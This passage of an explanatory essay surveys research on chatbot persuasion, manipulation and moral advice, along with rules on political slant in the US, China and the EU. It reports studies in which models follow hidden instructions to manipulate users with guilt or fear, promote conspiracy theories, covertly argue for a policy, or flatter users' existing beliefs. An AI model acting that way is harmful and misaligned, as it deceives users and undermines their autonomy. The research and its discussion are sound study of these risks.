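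The order's main example of ideology was "diversity, equity and inclusion", a label for policies meant to help under-represented groups. Critics objected that a government isn't neutral if it singles out its opponents' ideas as ideology. Supporters could reply that a buyer is entitled to decide what it wants and that civil servants shouldn't get lectures from their software. The order's principles resemble what OpenAI and Anthropic already say they want. The rule covers only slants introduced "on purpose", so a slant that a model picked up by accident from its training text wouldn't break it, although it would affect users just as much.

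In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and asked them to write the two principles into contracts. Sellers had to supply documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report biased answers. The guidance relies more on disclosure than on an official test of bias, which is probably wise given how much the existing tests disagree. The order applied only to federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to all its customers might change it for all of them.

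China openly requires chatbots offered to the public on the mainland to follow a political outlook. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. The measures also prohibit discrimination and require steps to make answers more accurate.

A 2024 technical standard explains how providers should test for this. They compile at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. A provider therefore can't comply by refusing every political question, and the model's answers must also pass checks on their content.

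These demands are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. A chatbot that openly described the killings of June 1989 would satisfy the Model Spec but put its provider in serious trouble in China. The provider could avoid that trouble if the chatbot gave only a positive history of Tiananmen Square, but this would violate the Model Spec.

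## Informing, persuading and manipulating

A history of Tiananmen Square that leaves out the killings can mislead readers even if every sentence is true. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish informing people from persuading or manipulating them. The aim and method of a reply also matter.

Persuading has a different aim from informing. In the minimum wage example, only the persuading model started from a conclusion and picked facts to lead the user to it. A model manipulates rather than persuades when it influences someone by means that bypass their reasoning or exploit weaknesses in it.

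Philosophers dispute whether a model can have aims of its own, but the boundary between informing and persuading doesn't depend on the answer, because the aim may belong to the company that wrote the system prompt. A researcher can look for that aim by giving a model ten studies of a bus subsidy, then replacing them with ten that found the opposite. A model that is informing will change its account, while one that is persuading will cite other facts to support the same conclusion.

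The boundary between persuading and manipulating is harder to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main accounts. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden, but guilt trips are manipulative even though their targets can usually recognize them. The second treats it as trickery that leaves someone with a false belief, a misplaced emotion or too much attention on something unimportant. This account doesn't cover nagging, which better fits the third, where manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Some philosophers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. Appealing to emotion isn't manipulative in itself, since a graphic picture of a smoker's lung may give a fair idea of the risk.

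### Three test cases

Suppose a user asks what would happen if her town closed its high street to cars. The model lists five true points against the plan and leaves out that shops in similar towns sold more afterwards. This is persuasion, and whether it is also manipulation depends on how she understands the list. She would know that something was missing if she had asked for the case against the plan, but she asked an open question, so she will reasonably read the list as a fair summary. Askell and Carlsmith count selective emphasis and technically true statements as ways of deceiving someone.

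A mother tells a chatbot that the measles vaccine causes autism. It replies that large studies have found no link, and explains how they compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children. This reply both informs her and tries to change her mind. Trying to persuade her isn't wrong in itself, because she can check the studies and the chatbot would have reported a link if they had found one. If it added that a good mother wouldn't hesitate to vaccinate, it would be manipulating her, even though its conclusion would still be true.

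Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father died of a stroke, then asks whether to take the blood-pressure pills his doctor prescribed. The chatbot mentions his father's stroke because a parent's stroke raises a person's own risk. Askell and Carlsmith allow appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, as this one is. Suppose he then asks an online shop's chatbot about garlic capsules, and it tells him how suddenly a stroke can take a father from his children. That is also accurate, but if the capsules don't prevent strokes, his fear isn't a relevant reason to buy them.

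Every reply has to emphasise something, but that doesn't justify every choice of emphasis. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, and the order can affect what a patient decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another but aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

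As a rule of thumb, Askell and Carlsmith consider it a red flag for manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, or that would upset them if they found out. A model could easily tell the man that it mentioned his father because of the inherited risk, but the shop's chatbot could hardly tell him that frightened customers buy more.

The test is less useful for tactics that are already in the open, because a guilt trip is still manipulative when it is disclosed. It can also raise false alarms. The mother might be annoyed to learn that the model had set out to change her mind, even though it used sound evidence. And a model whose training left it comfortable with frightening people would pass the first half of the test too easily.

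Giving a model a persuasive goal may itself lead it to manipulate people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided information cards. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt. Another had the hidden goal without those instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone.

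In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the first version contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the second. Appeals to fear were among the most common tactics. The researchers didn't test a model without a goal, so the goal may not explain all of the 8.8%. On policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the extra manipulation made no significant difference. On investments, the extra manipulation strengthened more people's existing leanings.

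### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after talking to one of 19 models. Most of the models had instructions to persuade the participants. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved people about 9 points, compared with a control group. The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

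| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 points |
| Newer post-training of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 points |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, in open models | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and showed the user the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the help of a leading developer.

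Tailoring arguments to each user added little to chatbots' persuasiveness, although many people had feared it would. Models were more persuasive when they included many checkable claims, and each extra claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Techniques from political psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

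Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation had about one inaccurate claim.

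The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it worked. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly, but it didn't become more persuasive. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones.

Instructing a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The instruction made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 percentage points to 13.

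Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with campaign advertising. Talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, and the typical conversation included more than 600 words from the chatbot. Part of the chatbot's advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

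*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models using the same chat window and task. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had paid time to research them. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
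| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed and length. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. A voter reading a leaflet at her own pace might therefore be harder to persuade than someone facing a new claim every 20 or 30 seconds.

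Listeners were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

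### Whether truth has an advantage

If listeners can't tell which claims are accurate, true conclusions may be no easier to argue for than false ones. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with a chatbot could durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, but their chatbot argued only against the theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments both for and against them.

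The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each person to a model told to argue either for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief, excluding GPT-5.2.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
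| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the model was not consistently better at correcting people than at misleading them. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o made little difference, but the accuracy instruction cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds and barely changed the corrective effect.

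The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't do so, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. It must have risen by about 8 points in the rest, because

0.85 × 7.9 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.6.

So even when the model did argue for the theory, accuracy made it less convincing, but still far from harmless. A model can mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. For example, it can mention that NASA lost the original tapes of the first Moon landing without adding that recordings of the broadcast survive. An accuracy rule applied one sentence at a time would allow this.

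Even without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build some resistance to such instructions into a model, but the other three recent models in the experiment mostly complied.

On other measures, arguing for the truth had more effect than arguing against it. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved 7% that far. In the last experiment, people wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory made them much less willing to post in its favour, while arguing for it had little effect on what they would post.

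Corrections also worked. After GPT-4o promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutting its false claims reduced belief in the theory to below its starting level. But this correction came immediately and included an explicit statement that the model had misled people. Someone misled by a chatbot outside a study may never get a correction.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the conversations. In everyday use, people choose the subject, and it is rarely politics, but they may use the same chatbot for months and come to trust it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the effect of hidden persuasion in these conditions.

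Researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about something unrelated.

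Velez and colleagues expected to reach nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks only a third had seen any mention of basic income. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw a mention.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
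| Shift on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert persuasion, and low exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on the people they reached was about twice the overall effect, at 0.068 SD. This is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD.

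The argument may have been too brief to do more, or its effect may have worn off before the final survey. Among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 SD. This comparison isn't randomised, but it is consistent with other experiments in which effects faded. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

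People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.1 SD. A company that pushed harder might change more minds, but it would probably lose more customers and be easier for outsiders to catch.

The results are good evidence that slipping one political argument into everyday conversations is an inefficient way to change minds. They are weaker evidence about other topics. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to money and work, so they would expect even smaller effects on views about abortion. But a chatbot that favours certain products can promote them without changing the subject when a user asks which laptop to buy.

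An unintended slant would also differ from the covert campaign in that it would affect only the answers given to people who asked about the subject. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this. Before the eight weeks began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the covert campaign, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. A slant in ordinary answers could therefore shift attitudes more than a covert campaign, at least among people who ask.

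The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew with longer use. But much of the exposure came in the last three weeks, and eight weeks is short compared with the years someone may spend with one chatbot. A bigger company could also train a model to persuade, rather than just instruct it to do so. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

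### Whether persuasion by accurate evidence is harmless

Someone could accept all these findings and still see nothing wrong with persuasion, as long as the evidence is accurate. People who change their minds because of true facts have used their reason, and they know more than before. Campaigners, doctors and friends persuade people this way. On this view, developers should make their models accurate and let people decide for themselves.

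The main objection is that a model can mislead readers by selecting which true things to tell them. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a policy reduces employment, and economists have run 20 equally good studies of it. Each study that points to job losses should double those odds, and each that points the other way should halve them. If ten studies point each way, the full set leaves the odds even. But a model that describes only six of the studies pointing to job losses moves a trusting reader to odds of 2⁶, or 64 to 1.

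A reader who knew how the model had picked the studies should barely change their mind, because the model could probably have found six out of 20 that reported job losses even if the policy caused none. Knowing the model's aim therefore protects people, but they often don't recognise it. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories about as unbiased as the one that argued against them.

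Another objection is that persuaders differ in skill. Courts let lawyers argue one-sidedly because the other side has a lawyer too, but this works badly if only one of them is skilled. If one campaign has an AI and its rival has volunteers, the AI may win over more voters even when its case is weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could go to whoever can afford the best models, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one, and that much existing political advocacy is misleading.

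Persuading users with accurate information is easiest to justify when the question is settled and the user can see the chatbot's aim and check its sources, as with the mother and the vaccine. It is much harder to justify on contested questions, where a skilled advocate can find true facts for either side.

### Design choices and the law

Ordinary product decisions can turn an informing model into a persuading one, though few companies would tell a chatbot to manipulate people. A bank might instruct its chatbot to recommend the bank's own funds, limit its searches to pages that praise them, or let it bring up investments when a customer has only asked about her balance. Rewarding a model whenever a customer buys is a less obvious example. The model can learn whatever tactics increase sales without anyone choosing them, much as the system that picked replies by predicted persuasiveness did.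 A company can move a model back toward informing by telling it to give the strongest contrary evidence and to disclose whose products it is promoting.

*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to the compliance guide *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*, the ban took effect on 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

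The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the final ban as applying even when nobody intended to manipulate. On that reading, the ban could cover a model that learned manipulative tactics from sales figures, although a company could argue that the word "purposefully" requires intent.

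The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what philosophers would call manipulation. The ban could well apply if the shop's chatbot frightened the man into replacing his blood-pressure pills with garlic capsules, but probably not if he only wasted £10 on them. It would also be hard to apply to a secret campaign about basic income, because a slightly changed opinion does no obvious harm to anyone's health or finances. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, partly because a developer can measure a model's tactics before releasing it. They also say that harms too small to matter to one person may add up across a society.

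## Moral and personal advice

A chatbot can influence a decision without any hidden aim, because people often ask it what to do. Suppose Nadia works nights in a care home, where staff check on each resident every two hours and sign a sheet to confirm it. She learns that her colleague Paul signed for a round he never did. He says that he was on the phone to the hospital about his daughter, that nobody was harmed, and that it won't happen again. Nadia asks a chatbot whether to report him.

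If a user asks a chatbot whether to report someone and it replies "Yes, report him", it is instructing her. She could reasonably take its word for the boiling point of ethanol, but many philosophers think something would be wrong with taking its word on this, even if the answer is correct.

### Whether moral questions are different

A decade before ChatGPT, Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as readily as a map app gives directions. Howell thinks it is fine to depend on the map app but not on Google Morals, even if there are moral truths and the app gets them right.

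He finds some kinds of moral deference more worrying than others. He sees little wrong with Nadia relying on someone else only for facts, such as how often residents fall at night. He is more troubled if she already cares about both loyalty and the residents' safety but lets someone else decide which should come first. This is worse when she doesn't know which values the adviser is applying, and with a chatbot she usually won't. He objects most to her adopting a value she never held, such as the view that loyalty to colleagues counts for nothing.

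Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim that comes without reasons. She accepts that Nadia could learn from it what she ought to do. But Nadia would still lack moral understanding, which Hills defines as a set of abilities. If p is a moral truth and q is the reason for it, someone who understands why p is true can

1. follow another person's explanation of why p is true;
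2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude p from q;
4. reach the right conclusion, p′, from the facts of a similar case, q′;
5. give q as the explanation when told p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when told p′.

Suppose Nadia should report Paul because residents depend on checks that only an honest sheet can confirm. If she knows only that she should report him, that won't help her with a similar case, such as a colleague who invents temperature readings for the medicine fridge. People usually have to learn to apply reasons to new cases through practice, as they do with swimming.

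Hills also thinks that understanding affects the moral worth of an action. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a third person, who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make the action right, so she doesn't count it as morally worthy.

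Sarah McGrath, another philosopher who is wary of moral deference, points out that moral experts are hard to identify. Nadia could test a chatbot on controversial moral questions only if she already knew the answers.

David Enoch takes the other side in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a better judge is sometimes admirable and even required. If Nadia would choose rightly in 70% of cases like this one and an adviser would do so in 85%, deferring halves her risk of doing wrong, from 30% to 15%. This is a strong argument when a mistake would harm other people. Nadia may gain understanding by working it out herself, but a mistake could hurt a resident.

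*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that people rely on moral testimony whenever they take moral advice. In one example, Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her, so she asks someone else. Susan has good reason to do this, because she may be biased in her friends' favour and the other person may be better at recognising bullying. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which also improves with experience.

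Sliwa replies to McGrath that the lack of an independent check affects Nadia's own moral judgement as much as anyone else's, so it can't be a reason to prefer her own. She also denies that testimony gets in the way of understanding, since an adviser can explain that something is wrong because it is cruel. Finally, Sliwa argues that people who ignored advice they thought reliable, just to make their actions worthier, would deserve blame.

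The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hills does not object to advice that a person critically assesses, and accepts that people whose own judgement is too biased may sometimes defer. McGrath (2023) now argues that moral deference can be perfectly appropriate, though she thinks this is compatible with scepticism about moral expertise. A chatbot usually gives reasons along with its verdict, so whether the user is deferring depends largely on whether they consider those reasons.

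Sliwa's defence does not extend to controversial questions, and this limit matters for chatbots. In an example she takes from Hills, Eleanor wonders whether eating meat is wrong, asks a trustworthy friend and accepts his answer. Sliwa thinks this is a mistake because the question is controversial, and an equally trustworthy friend might have told Eleanor the opposite. The same would apply to accepting one expert's view that a painting is by Monet when other experts call it a fake. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* makes the related argument that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself.

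If Paul had skipped rounds for months and a resident had lain on the floor until morning, almost all informed people would agree that Nadia should report him, and a chatbot could simply tell her so. If he missed only one round, thoughtful people would probably disagree about reporting him, and a bare "yes" or "no" would give her little reason to change her mind. The chatbot could help more by explaining what such homes usually require of staff and the reasons for each choice. But it has only her account, so it can't correct for a bias she doesn't mention, such as a dislike of Paul.

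### How much the advice influences people

In an early experiment, published in 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers when asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They then showed 767 Americans one of its arguments, for or against the sacrifice, before asking what they thought themselves. People's judgements shifted towards the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said it hadn't influenced them.

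*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations instead of single statements. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated the immorality of several acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. They rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 did so again about two weeks later.

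| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Ratings of the acts that people discussed with the neutral chatbot didn't change significantly. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but only its standardised size grew. The average ratings moved by another 0.2 points or so, a change that could easily be due to chance. The sample was big enough to detect a large effect but too small to measure it precisely or show whether it grew. The participants were also young volunteers recruited through one university, so the results may not apply to other people.

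Another problem with the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between, and this would look like persuasion. Ratings with the neutral chatbot averaged close to the middle, where rises and falls would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed people towards the extremes would have been a better test.

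They also conclude that people didn't notice the persuasion, because people rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. That is only indirect evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a view and still like it.

Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that participants considered human advisers more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday dilemmas.

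Some people also rate a model's moral advice highly. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, who may prefer a thorough and tactful reply whether or not its conclusion is sound. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites several studies in which people found models' moral advice more balanced or empathetic than a human's, but notes that people remain reluctant to give machines moral authority.

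People may change their judgement without changing what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred an AI's advice to a person's in live conversations, but neither changed their behaviour when real incentives were at stake. Earlier work it cites found that advice promoting dishonesty, from either a person or an AI, did make people more dishonest. Nadia's decision differs from both experiments because she came for advice on a choice she has to make anyway.

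### What users hand over

Experiments can't show how often people let a chatbot make such decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, Claude's developer.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might make her judgement inauthentic by pressuring her into ranking economic growth above nature when that isn't what she cares about. Or she might send a public comment it drafted that misstates her position, so that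 her action doesn't fit her values.

It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to do these things. A smaller model removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. Anthropic's summary gives approximate rates.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | A severe case |
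|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user |
| Inauthentic value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Misaligned actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

Actions had the most moderate cases but the fewest severe ones. Many people let Claude make an isolated decision or write an important message, but very few let it run their lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

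Users had usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and they rarely pushed back. The most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs was by agreeing with what they already thought, often about another person's motives. It most often risked distorting their actions by writing complete scripts for them. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said of it, "it wasn't me".

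Sharma and colleagues found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because a user who regretted a message was counted only if they said so in the same conversation.

The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words or judgements and regretted it, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. It was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. As with the GPT-4o update, training a model on such ratings could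 reward replies that harm users.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by predicting which ones people would prefer. They used it to choose among 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set of replies.

The gradings are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 was within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" would count as agreeing with "severe". For value judgements, a conversation gets the best grade if Claude helps the user clarify her own values without imposing a judgement. This standard is closer to Hills's view of moral advice than to that of Sliwa, who would see nothing wrong with Nadia regularly consulting a reliable adviser about fairness. Sharma and colleagues agree that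 deference isn't harmful in itself, but their scale rates regular reliance on Claude for value judgements as a moderate risk even when its advice is good.

### Advisers that recommend, question or flag

Philosophers were designing artificial moral advisers before chatbots became popular. The simplest design only recommends an action. This is quick, and it fits Enoch's argument if the adviser is reliable, but it teaches the user little. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, calls this kind of teaching transmission, because the learner gets second-hand knowledge. She contrasts it with propagation, which gives people knowledge of their own.

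Models don't always give a verdict, even when users ask for one. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) tested four models, all now old, on 690 invented accounts of everyday conflicts, based on disputes that had divided readers of an online forum. Each account came with a request to say who was in the wrong. No model refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while the other three more often offered thoughts without one. An explicit verdict on a dispute like this may leave the user unaware that other people would disagree.

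In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers instead proposed a Socratic assistant that would ask questions, supply facts, and point out vague terms and contradictions. They rejected machines that apply built-in values or calculate what a user should do from her stated values, because both leave her too little thinking to do. A Socratic assistant might ask Nadia, "Would you report someone you didn't like for the same thing?" If she said yes, she would have to explain why Paul is different, and in doing so would practise the abilities on Hills's list.

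Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider the danger that people who get moral advice from machines will lose the skill of judging for themselves. In moral judgment, as in programming, people most need to keep the skills they use to check the machine. Someone who can't weigh loyalty against safety can't easily tell whether a chatbot has weighed them well.

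The Socratic design has drawbacks too. Nadia may have only ten minutes before her shift, and more questions may not help her, just as they may not help a pupil who is stuck. Questions can also steer her, as they could steer users on the minimum wage. "How would you feel if it were your mother in that room?" points towards reporting Paul as clearly as a recommendation would.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes something in between. The research organisation, which studies the effects of advanced AI, drafted text that a developer could add to its document on how its models should behave. The draft describes the model as an adviser, "not a decision-maker". The model should ask questions when it knows too little, and give a recommendation when it knows enough and the user wants one. If the user has overlooked something important, the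 model should raise it openly and say that it is a separate point. It should do so more readily when the stakes are high.

In one of Forethought's sample scenarios, an aide to a US senator asks which two or three of a dozen health bills the senator should prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and that voters in her state will like, because her seat isn't very safe. In the ideal reply, the model picks bills that meet these criteria. It then says "One thing I'll flag separately" and mentions a bill on preparing for pandemics. It says the bill probably scores badly on both criteria but could matter enormously in another pandemic. Then it returns to the aide's question.

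The aide can see which part of the reply answers her question, so she can ignore the rest. If the model had quietly put the pandemic bill in its top three, she couldn't have told the two apart. But the model still has to choose what to flag, and Forethought's choice reflects its own view of what matters. Another adviser might have mentioned what the bills would cost taxpayers.

Forethought suggests asking whether the user would thank the model for widening the discussion, "either now or in hindsight". The ratings of Claude's conversations suggest that immediate thanks are a poor guide, and a model can only guess what the user will think later. Forethought calls its conclusions very tentative. It wrote the ideal replies itself and compared them with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but it didn't test whether any of the replies led people to better decisions.

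Under the draft, a chatbot might first ask Nadia whether Paul has done this before. If he hasn't, it could say that it leans towards her asking him to tell the manager himself, and give enough of its reasoning for her to reject the recommendation if she disagrees. It could separately mention that some residents may be unable to speak up if nobody checks on them.

### When the user has already decided

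Suppose a man of 58 with a heart condition tells a chatbot that he has entered a week-long desert race. His cardiologist advised him not to run. He understands the risk and would rather take it than spend his life wondering, and he asks for a training plan. Entering the race is legal, and he is the person most likely to be harmed.

A chatbot that refused because the race is bad for him would be acting paternalistically, meaning that it would be interfering with his choice, against his wishes, for his own good. This goes further than correcting a belief unasked, because he may know all the facts and care more about the race than the chatbot's developer would. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a passer-by may hold back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain and the person knows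 about it, Mill thought the choice should be his.

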